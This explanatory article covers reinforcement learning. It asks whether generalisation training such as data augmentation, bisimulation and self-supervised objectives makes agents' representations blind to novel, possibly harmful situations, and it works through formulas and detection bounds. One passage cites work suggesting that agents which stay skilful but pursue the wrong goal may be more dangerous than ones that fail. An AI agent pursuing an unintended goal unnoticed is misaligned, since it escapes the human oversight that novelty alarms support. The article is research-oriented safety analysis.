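# Does training reinforcement learning agents to generalise make them worse at detecting novel situations?

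## Coping with new situations and noticing them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Researchers have applied it to games, robots and the control of nuclear fusion experiments. An agent trains in a limited set of situations, often in simulation, and then works in a world that keeps changing. Its designers want it to keep working when its surroundings differ from those in training. They also want a signal that the surroundings have changed, so that a person or a backup controller can step in. Several training methods help agents cope with unfamiliar surroundings, including data augmentation, invariant representations, auxiliary objectives and domain randomisation. All of them teach an agent to treat some differences as unimportant. It is an open question whether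 they also weaken the signal that something is new.

### An agent and its training

A wheeled robot carries parcels around a warehouse. At each step it receives an *observation*, such as a camera image and the readings from its wheels, and responds with an *action*, such as a speed and a turn. The warehouse then changes to a new state, and the training program gives the robot a *reward*, perhaps +10 for a delivered parcel, −5 for a collision and a small deduction for every second that passes. The observation contains only what the robot's sensors detect of the state, which is the full condition of the warehouse, including the puddle behind the next shelf.

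The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery worth 10 points a hundred steps away adds about 3.7 to the return. Many agents also have a *value function*, or *critic*, which estimates the return to expect from the current situation. If the critic also takes a possible action as input, its estimates are called Q-values. The network turns the camera image into internal numbers, called the *representation*, before it chooses an action.

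Engineers eventually freeze the policy and put the robot to work. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls this "zero-shot", meaning that the policy gets no further training in the places where it will operate.

### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. Situations like the training ones are in-distribution, and situations unlike them are out-of-distribution (OOD), so both labels depend on the training set. A wet floor is OOD for a robot that trained only on dry concrete, but not for one whose simulator included puddles.

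Movement alone is no shift either. Forklifts that follow a fixed rule alter the scene every second, and the shift comes only when the rule changes. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by splitting one step of interaction into the parts that generate it:

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

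From left to right, these are the state s (at the start of a run, the starting conditions), the observation o that the state produces, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. A shift is a change in at least one of the mechanisms that produce them. A new aisle layout can change the starting conditions. New lamps or dust on the lens can change how the same shelves look to the robot. A compressed copy of the network may choose slightly different actions from the original. Water on the floor changes the dynamics, because the same command to the wheels now moves the robot somewhere else. The reward can change because the goal does, for instance when the warehouse starts to handle glass and a fast delivery is no longer a good one.

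Some of these changes are much easier to detect than others. New lamps alter every image. On a wet floor, each image may look ordinary, and only the way the robot moves in response to commands changes. A changed goal may not affect the robot's sensor readings. Wibowo and colleagues construct an example of a shift that is hidden at first. Before the shift, 70% of runs begin with the agent on the left, and the camera image is accurate. After it, only 30% begin there, but the image is mirrored. "Left" appears in 70% of the starting observations in both cases, so they don't reveal the change until the agent moves and its movements appear mirrored.

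The word "semantic" can confuse newcomers because its meaning varies between fields. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) uses "sensory" for anomalies in the observations and "semantic" for anomalies in the dynamics. In work on image classifiers, a semantic shift usually means a new class of object (*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021, is a standard survey). Plain words such as "appearance" and "dynamics" avoid the confusion.

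RL also has a complication that image classification lacks, because an agent's actions help to determine what it observes next. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) stress this point in *OOD-RL-Bench*, which presents their benchmark for detectors. Through those actions, a shift in dynamics can lead to a shift in observations. For example, a robot that overshoots a turn on a wet floor ends up facing a wall at an angle it never encountered in training.

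### Two separate abilities

OOD generalisation means maintaining performance when the situation differs from training. It is usually measured by the return in the new situation. Many papers also report the generalisation gap, which is the return in the training environments minus the return in the test environments. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the gap alone, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere and so has a gap of about zero. They also distinguish unseen environments from OOD ones. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, an agent typically trains on 200 levels and is tested on the full range of levels. The test levels are mostly new, but they come from the same generator as the training levels. A policy moved from a simulator to a real warehouse faces a harder problem, because the warehouse is outside the training distribution.

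Novelty detection (here the same thing as OOD detection) means signalling that the present situation differs from training. The signal is useful because it can prompt a response. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that parks itself at the side of the road. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) point out in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that without such a signal, an industrial robot in an unfamiliar work setting could take actions fatal to the people beside it.

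These definitions allow an agent to have both abilities. In *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues imagine a self-driving car crossing a continent. It should drive as usual past houses in an unfamiliar style, but hand control to the driver at a new type of intersection. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) sets the same two requirements for image classifiers, which should cope with changed appearance and detect changed meaning. Training the car to ignore house styles would be a problem if it also made the car mistake new intersections for familiar ones.

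### How a detector works

A detector scores each situation, with higher scores for stranger ones, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. It usually has no examples of novelty to learn from, so it must learn from recordings of normal operation. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) fit the detector to normal behaviour using 30 clean runs of each trained policy. They then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from separate clean runs, so about one ordinary step in twenty raises a false alarm, or about fifty in a run of a thousand steps.

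With a lower threshold, a detector catches more novel situations but also raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this area equals the probability that a random novel case scores above a random familiar one, with ties counting one half. Suppose three familiar cases score 1, 2 and 3, and two novel ones score 2.5 and 4. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

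A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare novel situations are. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) includes this caution about unequal base rates. If ten of 10,000 warehouse runs are novel, a detector that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce nine true alarms and about five hundred false ones.

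The score can come from three places.

- The raw observation. A simple detector measures how far the current sensor readings lie from their average in training, in units of their usual spread.
- The agent's own network. The score may depend on the representation, on the probabilities of the actions or on the critic. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, for example, train several copies of an agent and compare the spread of their Q-values with a threshold. Copies that learned from the same situations should agree there and may diverge elsewhere.
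- A separate model. One common type predicts the next state from the present state and the action, and its prediction error is the score. On the wet floor such a model expects a turn that does not happen.

Aviation guidance makes a similar division. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the European regulator EASA distinguishes between monitoring a system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation.

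What a detector can notice depends heavily on its input. If training has removed colour from the agent's representation, a detector that uses the representation cannot notice a change in colour, but one that uses the camera image still can. This also applies when the detector is a separate model, since its input can be either the agent's representation or raw observations. Training can affect even a detector that uses raw images, because the agent's behaviour changes what the camera records. A robot that handles a wet floor well stays on its usual track, so its camera records the usual views.

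### Harmless and harmful changes

A change is harmless if the trained policy still does well under it, and harmful if the policy's return falls or it does damage. Damage is included separately because rewards are incomplete. For example, a robot whose reward doesn't account for scraping shelves can scrape them repeatedly and still get full return.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, illustrate the difference between coping with a new situation and noticing it with CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. They changed the physics while the agent kept planning with a fixed model of the original physics. The agent balanced the pole equally well across a wide range of gravity values, even though its model still assumed the old one, but it did worse when a constant sideways force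 acted on the cart. They call a change in the world that does little or no harm to performance on the task "managed" novelty. They also distinguish between what is new in the world, what is new in the observations and what the agent itself registers as new, and they note that an agent can ignore a novelty and still perform well.

Whether an alarm on a harmless change is a mistake depends on what the alarm is for. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a safety monitor should catch a model's errors, and that difference from the training data is a poor proxy for error. By their standard, a monitor raises a false alarm when it flags an unfamiliar input that the model handles correctly, and misses an error when it fails to flag a familiar input that the model gets wrong. They add that the boundary of "in-distribution" is unclear.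 When they brightened photographs step by step, a classifier at one step had lost about 13 percentage points of accuracy but was still right more than 80% of the time, and there is no obvious rule for deciding whether that step counts as out-of-distribution.

Work on deployed prediction models has moved the same way. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reserves warnings for changes that significantly worsen performance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models for tabular data, calls a shift benign if the change in accuracy is no larger than sampling noise could explain, and counts an alarm on a benign shift as unnecessary.

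Unnecessary alarms can cause delays, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, treating them as four-way stops. The cars could also request a confirmation check, and so many did that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo responded with a fleetwide update to let the cars cross such intersections "more decisively". However the cars were trained, the case shows why a designer might want fewer alarms.

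A fair counterargument is that an alarm that signals only that something is new is useful because it can go off before any damage is done. Nobody can be sure that a change is harmless until the agent has acted under it, so Boult and colleagues assess the harm from a novelty only afterwards.

### Why alarms may become rarer

Suppose engineers retrain the warehouse robot with one of the generalisation methods, and its detector then raises half as many alarms in a test building. The drop could have three quite different explanations.

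The new training may cover the change. If the simulator now varies the grip of the floor, wet concrete is in-distribution and the detector should not raise an alarm. The robot has lost sensitivity only if novelty is measured against the old training set.

A change may also lie outside training but do no harm. For example, a robot trained on recoloured images might meet purple tarpaulins for the first time, drive past them correctly and raise no alarm. That suits an engineer who wants warnings of danger. If the engineer wants a record of everything new, the record is now incomplete, though the omission may not matter enough to justify an alarm.

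Retraining can also hide a harmful change from the detector. Suppose the new building uses red tape to mark floor panels too weak to carry the robot, and grey tape everywhere else. Training on recoloured images has made the network insensitive to colour, so both tapes produce the same representation. The robot drives onto a weak panel, and a detector that uses the representation gives the panel the same score as the rest of the floor. If the detector would have raised an alarm before the retraining, the retraining has impaired it.

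Only the red tape case is clearly an impairment. The wet concrete and purple tarpaulin cases may be just what the designer wanted, and counting alarms alone cannot distinguish the three. To do that, researchers need to state what each training set contained and check how well the policy performs under the change.

The impairment matters most in an agent that remains skilful. People notice a robot that spins its wheels or stops in the aisle even without a detector, but they do not notice one that moves smoothly towards the wrong place, so they have no reason to step in unless it raises an alarm. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that agents which keep their skills out of distribution but pursue the wrong goal might be more dangerous than agents which fail outright.

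## What augmentation, invariance and auxiliary objectives teach an agent to ignore

Whether retraining makes a network lose a difference, such as the one between red tape and grey, depends largely on its loss, the number that training tries to make small. An agent that learns Q-values starts from a loss like this one:

L = (Q(s, a) − y)², where y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The target y is the reward plus the network's own estimate of the return from the best next action a′. The input s is a short stack of recent camera images, which researchers in this field usually treat as the state. The colour of the tape affects this loss only if it makes the estimate better or worse, so a network trained on the loss alone might or might not encode it.

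Generalisation methods add to this loss or alter it. Some penalise the network for responding to a difference, so training tends to remove the difference from the network's representation. Others do not reward the network for encoding the difference, but traces may survive by accident and could still trigger a detector that uses the representation.

Somebody also has to decide which differences are unimportant. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides a camera image into a state, which matters to the task, and a context, which does not. Its examples of context for an autonomous car are the style of the buildings, the colour of the car and the number of people walking at the side of the road, although many safety engineers would want the representation to include the pedestrians.

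### Altered pictures with equal values

Data augmentation works on the finished picture. That separates it from domain randomisation, which changes the simulator itself.

A mild version is DrQ, short for data-regularised Q. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, start from transformations that leave the value of every action unchanged:

Q(s, a) = Q(t(s, ν), a)

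Here t(s, ν) is the altered picture and ν says how far to alter it. Their transformation is a small shift. The program pads each 84 × 84 image by four pixels on every side and cuts out a random 84 × 84 window, which moves the picture by up to four pixels. It then averages twice, once over K shifted copies of the next observation and once over M shifted copies of the present one:

y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q(t(s′, ν′ₖ), a′ₖ)

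L = (1/M) Σₘ (Q(t(s, νₘ), a) − y)²

The first average makes the target less noisy. The second average compares all M copies with a single target, so the loss is smallest when they all receive the same value. K and M were both 2 in most experiments.

DrQ shifts images so that agents can learn from less data. Without the shifts, agents did worse as their image encoders (the part of the network that produces the representation) grew from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, a sign of overfitting. With the shifts, agents did about equally well with the different encoders. DrQ trains the network to discard only the exact position of the picture, to within about 5% of its width. This might keep the network from registering that a camera has been knocked slightly out of line, but it doesn't train the network to ignore red tape.

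Kostrikov and colleagues used only shifts, partly because many alterations that are safe for image classifiers change the reward in RL. For example, mirroring an image of a cat doesn't change its label, but mirroring an agent's view of an aisle reverses the turn it should make.

Stronger augmentation adds foreign content. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) introduced the random overlay, which blends the observation o with an unrelated photograph ε:

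o_aug = 0.5 · o + 0.5 · ε

The result looks like a double exposure. The photographs come from Places, a collection of 1.8 million scenes.

Used carelessly, such alterations can wreck training. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, traced the trouble to two causes. If the program also alters the next observation, the target jumps about with every new alteration. And if the network learns from altered pictures only, they dominate training and its estimates get worse even for clean ones. Their method, SVEA, therefore computes the target from a clean picture and trains on both kinds:

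L = α (Q(φ(s), a) − y)² + β (Q(φ(s_aug), a) − y)²

The encoder is φ, and α and β are usually 0.5 each. Suppose the target for driving down an aisle is 8, and the network estimates 8 from the clean picture and 6 when a photograph of a beach covers it. The loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and it falls to zero only when both estimates are 8. The next time this moment comes up in training, the photograph may show a kitchen, but the target is still computed from the clean picture.

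The targets themselves vary a little, so write ȳ for their average given the state and action. The expected loss is then

α (Q(φ(s), a) − ȳ)² + β (Q(φ(s_aug), a) − ȳ)² + a constant

The program picks the photographs at random, regardless of the state, action or reward, so they don't help predict the target. As long as the aisle is still visible underneath, the loss is therefore smallest when both estimates equal ȳ. An overlay loss thus trains the agent to assign the same value to a picture with or without foreign content.

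The training target is the same whether the photograph shows a beach or a staircase, or anything else, even though a staircase in the aisle would be a serious hazard for a wheeled robot. This doesn't mean the robot would drive down a real staircase. The training photographs are half-transparent and a real staircase is solid, and the loss doesn't determine how the network generalises from one to the other.

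SVEA generalised better than its predecessors. When the agent had to catch a ball in a cup against video backgrounds, it scored 871 out of 1,000, compared with 318 for DrQ. Those scores are now out of date, and later work found a weakness in the method.

The gap is that SVEA requires equality only of the Q-values. The encoder may still respond to the photograph, provided that the later layers of the critic cancel the response. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this leaves the policy exposed, because it uses the same encoder but trains only on clean pictures. Their recipe, SADA, keeps SVEA's loss for the critic and adds altered pictures to the loss for the policy π:

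L = −Q(φ(o), π(φ(o_aug)))

In SADA, the policy chooses an action from the altered picture and the critic scores that action from the clean one, so the policy does best by acting as it would on the clean picture. (Half of each batch uses clean pictures for both.) Across six control tasks and twelve kinds of altered test environment, SADA averaged 674, SVEA 380 and DrQ 253. Most of the gain over SVEA came from rotated and shifted pictures, where SADA averaged 690 and SVEA 232. With changed colours and backgrounds, SADA averaged 658 and SVEA 527. The method also helped TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a world model, so it is not limited to one algorithm.

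Whether a novelty detector catches an alteration can depend on where in the network the alteration disappears. Under SVEA, a photograph might have no effect on the Q-values but still be present in the representation. A detector based on the spread of Q-values could then miss a change that a detector based on the representation would catch. SADA also constrains the actions, but like SVEA, it has no term that directly compares representations.

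Almuzairee and colleagues plotted the representations in two dimensions for agents trained on one task, making a simulated figure walk. Recoloured and overlaid pictures largely overlapped with the ordinary training pictures. Rotated and shifted pictures lay apart from them, even though SADA's policy handled them well. Their explanation is that a convolutional network can learn to cancel a change of colour but not a rotation.

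These results give mixed support for the suspected trade-off. The recoloured pictures overlap, as one would expect if augmentation hides novelty. The rotated pictures show that a policy can handle a change that its representation still encodes. Neither result measures detection, because such maps distort distances and the agents had seen all of these alterations in training.

The invariance is also incomplete. On the same walking task, SADA scored 825 with strongly changed colours but only 270 with the hardest video backgrounds, so those backgrounds evidently still affected the network's output.

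### States with the same rewards ahead

Augmentation requires an engineer to specify in advance which alterations are harmless. Bisimulation instead uses the reward to determine which differences can be ignored. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar, however different their images look.

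Exact equality is too brittle for continuous worlds, so researchers use a distance:

d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = max over a of [ (1 − c) · |R(sᵢ, a) − R(sⱼ, a)| + c · W(P(sᵢ, a), P(sⱼ, a); d) ]

R is the reward and P the distribution over next states. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein or "earth mover" distance, the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where the effort of each move is the amount of probability moved times the distance d between the two states. The definition is recursive because d appears on both sides.

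A three-state warehouse shows what it does. In state A the aisle is clear. State B is the same aisle with a balloon under the ceiling. In state C a pallet blocks the way. To keep the arithmetic short, the robot has one action, driving on. It earns 1 in A and in B and stays in the same kind of aisle. In C it earns −5 and remains stuck. With c = 0.9:

- d(A, B) = 0.1 × |1 − 1| + 0.9 × d(A, B), which only d(A, B) = 0 satisfies.
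- d(A, C) = 0.1 × |1 − (−5)| + 0.9 × d(A, C), so d(A, C) = 6. The distance between B and C is also 6.

The balloon is new and plainly visible, and it gets distance zero because it changes no reward, now or later.

Replace the balloon with a leaning stack of boxes that falls across the aisle one time in ten. The immediate rewards in A and B are still equal, but B now leads to C with probability 0.1:

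d(A, B) = 0.9 × (0.9 × d(A, B) + 0.1 × 6)

This gives about 2.8. Bisimulation therefore preserves information about delayed harm, as long as the harm lowers the reward and occurs during training. If the boxes never fell during training, the learned distance would be zero. It would also be zero if they fell only after the robot had passed and hit somebody else, and the reward counted only the robot's own deliveries.

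Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the distance into a training loss called Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC. The program takes pairs of remembered states, encodes them as zᵢ and zⱼ, and adjusts the encoder to reduce

J(φ) = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂(· | z̄ᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | z̄ⱼ, aⱼ)) )²

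P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next representation, and the bars mark values that training holds fixed in this step. The loss is zero when the distance between two representations equals the difference in reward plus the discounted difference in predicted futures. In the warehouse with the balloon and γ = 0.9, the distance between A and C in an exact solution is 60, because the loss lacks the factor 1 − c, but the distance between A and B is still zero. Any separation between the representations of the balloon picture and the plain one adds to the loss, so DBC penalises the network for recording the balloon.

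Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this. They trained agents with coloured circles drifting behind the figure the agents controlled, then tested them with natural videos in the background, and the learned representation transferred to the new backgrounds. In a simulated highway drive, the representation grouped scenes with an obstacle on the right, whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. The DBC agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from pixels.

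In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a representation learned for walking should also serve for running, since both depend on forward speed, but not for picking up objects, because the encoder would have learned to ignore them. They list detecting distribution shifts as future work and suggest using an ensemble of models like P̂. But such models take the representation as input, so they would lack the information the encoder had discarded.

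In practice, DBC does not fully match its definition. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, trained it in a two-dimensional maze and added five noise values to each observation. When the noise was redrawn at every step, the representation mostly ignored it, as it should. When the noise changed gradually, so that each value helped predict the next, the representation responded to it much more strongly. The model P̂ had learned to predict the noise, which made the futures of two otherwise identical states look different. In a warehouse, slowly changing daylight might persist in a DBC representation for the same reason, although it has no effect on the reward.

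In a second test, by contrast, the reward depended only on the robot's horizontal position, and the representation became much less sensitive to its vertical position, even though the robot could control that too. So a practical bisimulation loss can keep some irrelevant background and still drop information that would matter under another reward.

The approach is still used. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation loss to a world model that predicts representations instead of pixels. Its stated aim is to suppress visual features that don't matter to the task.

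### Objectives that do not use the reward

A robot rewarded only for delivering parcels gets little feedback in its first hours. Self-supervised objectives give it more to learn from by training it to predict one part of its experience from another. Training usually combines the loss from this prediction with the reward-based loss. None of the objectives below refers to the task, so each has its own rule for what information to discard.

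**Contrastive learning.** CURL, by Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, trains the network to recognise two crops of the same observation among crops of other observations. Each crop is an 84 × 84 window cut at random from a 100 × 100 picture. One gives the representation q, the other its match k₊, and the rest of the batch supplies the mismatches kᵢ:

L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / (exp(qᵀWk₊) + Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ)) ]

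The similarity score is qᵀWk, where W is a learned matrix. With one match and two mismatches, equal scores give a loss of log 3, about 1.10. If the match scores 2 points higher than the others, the loss drops to 0.24.

The loss penalises the network for encoding where the crop fell and rewards it for encoding anything that distinguishes one observation from another, even if it is irrelevant to the task. If lamp colour varies between runs, it helps the network find the matching crop, so the loss encourages the network to encode it. The colour of a floor that is the same grey in every training image doesn't help with matching, so the loss gives the network no incentive to encode it. It is unclear whether the network would register a red floor later.

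CURL was a landmark for learning from few examples, but later methods have surpassed its scores. In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) note follow-up results suggesting that most of CURL's benefit came from cropping rather than the contrastive loss.

**Predicting future representations.** The method of Schwarzer and colleagues, SPR, encodes the present observation and uses the next five actions to predict the five representations that will follow. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the true ones. The loss adds up how well they align:

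L = −Σₖ cos(ŷₜ₊ₖ, ỹₜ₊ₖ), for k = 1 to 5

Here ŷ is the predicted vector and ỹ the observed one, after a further projection. Perfect prediction gives −5.

An unpredictable detail, such as flicker on a faulty screen, makes prediction worse if the representation includes it, so training discourages including it. Including a forklift on a fixed route doesn't make prediction worse, because its motion is predictable. The usual version of SPR also randomly shifts the images and jitters their colours, which adds a penalty for responding to small changes in position or colour.

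An encoder that gave every observation the same representation would predict future representations perfectly but be useless. The reward-based loss discourages this, and Schwarzer and colleagues found that the separate target encoder also made a large difference. In 2020 SPR beat expert human scores on 7 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play.

**Inverse dynamics.** Here the network sees two observations, k steps apart, and predicts the first action the agent took between them:

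L = −log p(aₜ | φ(oₜ), φ(oₜ₊ₖ))

With k = 1 these are two successive observations. If the agent turns left between them, the network can infer the turn from how the shelves moved across the image. What the posters on the wall show doesn't help, so training encourages the network to encode what the agent can influence but not the posters' content.

Bastankhah and colleagues distinguish background from things that an agent cannot influence but that still matter. A robot cannot control a puddle, but the puddle changes what the robot's commands do. If training included puddles, knowing about them would help the network work out which command produced a given movement. A forklift at the far end of the aisle, however, may provide no information about the robot's last command, even though hitting it would reduce reward. Bisimulation would keep the forklift in the representation, but one-step inverse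 dynamics might drop it.

Looking further ahead helps, but *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) argues that common multi-step methods need a fixed number of steps, k, and that the chosen k may leave out information that matters for control.

The rule also fails if the agent that collected the data reacted to the background. If a robot swerves whenever a lamp flickers, for example, the flicker helps to predict the swerve. Bastankhah and colleagues showed this failure with AC-State, a multi-step version of inverse dynamics. They steered a point through a maze using a mix of the direction of a goal and an irrelevant noise signal. The learned representation largely ignored the noise when the steering was 95% independent of it, but increasingly encoded it at 60% and 20%.

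Their own alternative uses *empowerment*, a measure of how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. The agent practises a range of behaviours, called skills, while a network predicts which skill the agent was using from the starting state and a later state. Noise that the agent cannot affect does not help with this prediction. In three simulated environments, changes in the features that mattered for control produced at least about a thousand times more variance in the representation than changes in the noise did.

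In one test directly relevant to novelty detection, they trained the maze agent with noise that was independent from step to step, then gave it noise with correlations it had never encountered. The representation stayed invariant, which is a success for generalisation. The new noise changed the statistics of the observations, harmlessly in this case, but a detector that used only this representation would have had very little evidence of the change.

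**Reconstruction.** The last objective trains a second network, a decoder D, to redraw the observation from the representation. In its simplest form the loss is the squared error over all pixels:

L = ‖o − D(φ(o))‖²

The representation has to contain nearly everything visible, including posters, lamps and the colour of the tape, but it can omit whatever covers few pixels. An 84 × 84 colour image consists of 21,168 numbers, and a two-by-two-pixel object accounts for 12 of them, less than 0.1%. A small obstacle far down the aisle therefore counts for much less than a large cloud seen through the skylight.

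This thoroughness can hurt performance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a reconstruction-based method generally did best when the background was plain, but DBC did substantially better once natural videos played behind the figure. Reconstruction, the only objective here that gives an agent a strong reason to preserve unfamiliar scenery, therefore also coped worst with it in those experiments. That fits the suspected trade-off, but the tests measured only returns, and nobody ran a detector on the representations.

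### What each objective keeps and drops

These are tendencies on the training data, and a network can depart from them on inputs unlike any it was trained on. The last column gives the main qualification for each.

| Objective | Tends to drop | Tends to keep | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts (DrQ) | Exact position of the picture, within four pixels | Whatever helps to estimate the return, colour included | Mild, and aimed at learning from less data |
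| Strong augmentation of the critic (SVEA) | Effect of foreign image content on Q-values | Parts of the scene that predict the return | The representation may still contain the foreign content |
| Strong augmentation of critic and policy (SADA) | Effect of foreign content, rotation and large shifts on Q-values and actions | Parts of the scene that predict the return | Rotated pictures keep distinct representations |
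| Bisimulation (DBC) | Anything with no effect on present or later reward | Anything that changes reward, even after a delay | In practice, gradually changing noise persists |
| Contrastive learning (CURL) | Position of the crop; features common to all training pictures | Whatever distinguishes one training observation from another | Relevance to the task plays no part |
| Future representations (SPR) | Unpredictable detail; small shifts and colour changes if augmented | Predictable features, relevant or not | Needs safeguards against a constant representation |
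| Inverse dynamics (AC-State) | Background that reveals nothing about the agent's actions | What the agent influences, and conditions that alter its influence | Keeps background that the data-collecting agent reacted to |
| Empowerment | Features with no bearing on control | Outcomes the agent can bring about | Stayed invariant to unfamiliar noise in a maze |
| Pixel reconstruction | Small or faint details | Nearly everything else in the picture | Lower returns with busy backgrounds |

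## Theory: when an insensitive representation must miss a change

A detector that uses only the representation misses the red tape because training has completely removed the tape's colour from the representation. Training rarely removes a feature completely, though, and how much detection suffers is less obvious when a trace remains. A short calculation gives an upper bound on how well any such detector can perform.

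### A ceiling for every detector

Write P for the distribution of representations in familiar situations and Q for their distribution in novel ones. With a fixed threshold, a detector raises an alarm whenever the representation falls in some region A. Its false-alarm rate is then P(A) and its true-alarm rate is Q(A). The *total variation distance* t is the largest gap between the two that any region can give:

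t = max over A of [Q(A) − P(A)]

If P and Q are identical, t is 0, and if they don't overlap, it is 1. By definition, no detector's true-alarm rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than t.

A ceiling on the AUROC follows. At a false-alarm rate of x, the true-alarm rate is at most x + t, and it can't exceed 1 either. The area under the curve is therefore at most

∫₀¹ min(x + t, 1) dx = (1 − t)²/2 + t(1 − t) + t = 1 − (1 − t)²/2

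The bound is 0.5 for t = 0 and 0.875 for t = 0.5. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) derives it for detectors of AI-generated images, and *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) cites an older bound of the same form. The argument applies to any detector.

Encoding the observations can lower t but cannot raise it. Every alarm region A in the representation corresponds to the set of observations that the encoder φ maps into A. A detector on the raw observations could therefore raise exactly the same alarms, and it could also use other regions. The encoder can lower t only if it maps different observations to the same representation.

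Even raw observations cannot reveal every change. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a model that ranks company shares. If the inputs keep their distribution and only the right answers change, no detector that uses the model's scores alone can beat chance. In a check on photographs, pooled scores from 10,000 images gave an AUROC of 0.955 when the images had changed, and exactly 0.500 when only their labels had. When the warehouse starts to handle glass, the right actions may likewise change while the observations keep their distribution. Outcomes such as breakages would reveal the change. Sanderink also had to monitor outcomes, which gave an AUROC of 0.796 on the market data.

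Researchers can estimate t from below by training a classifier to tell familiar representations from novel ones. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives the lower bound as the sum of the classifier's accuracies on the two groups, minus 1. If the classifier correctly labels 80% of the familiar cases and 70% of the novel ones, t is at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. A classifier's failure is much weaker evidence that t is small, since a better classifier might succeed.

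### A warning lamp

Suppose a warning lamp hangs in the warehouse and was off throughout training. One feature, meaning one number in the representation, averages 0 while the lamp is off and 3 while it is on. Everything else in the picture makes this number fluctuate along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best detector simply uses the number as its score, so its AUROC is the chance that a random lamp-on value exceeds a random lamp-off value. The difference between two such values averages 3 and has a standard deviation of √2, which gives

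AUROC = N(3/√2) ≈ 0.98

where N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The total variation distance is 2N(3/2) − 1, or about 0.87.

Now let training on recoloured images make the network less sensitive to the lamp.

| What training does to the feature | Shift | Noise | t | Ceiling on AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
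| Cuts the lamp's effect tenfold, leaves other noise alone | 0.3 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Cuts the lamp's effect and the noise tenfold | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Removes the lamp's effect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, shelves and shadows still change the feature as much as before, and these changes hide the lamp's effect. In the third row, the feature has only been rescaled. A small response to novelty is therefore not evidence of damage unless we also know how large the noise is.

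That holds for the best detector, but the scale of the features can still hurt a crude one. Suppose the third row also had a second feature, unrelated to the lamp, with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that adds the squares of the two features without first dividing each by its usual spread gets an AUROC of only about 0.56.

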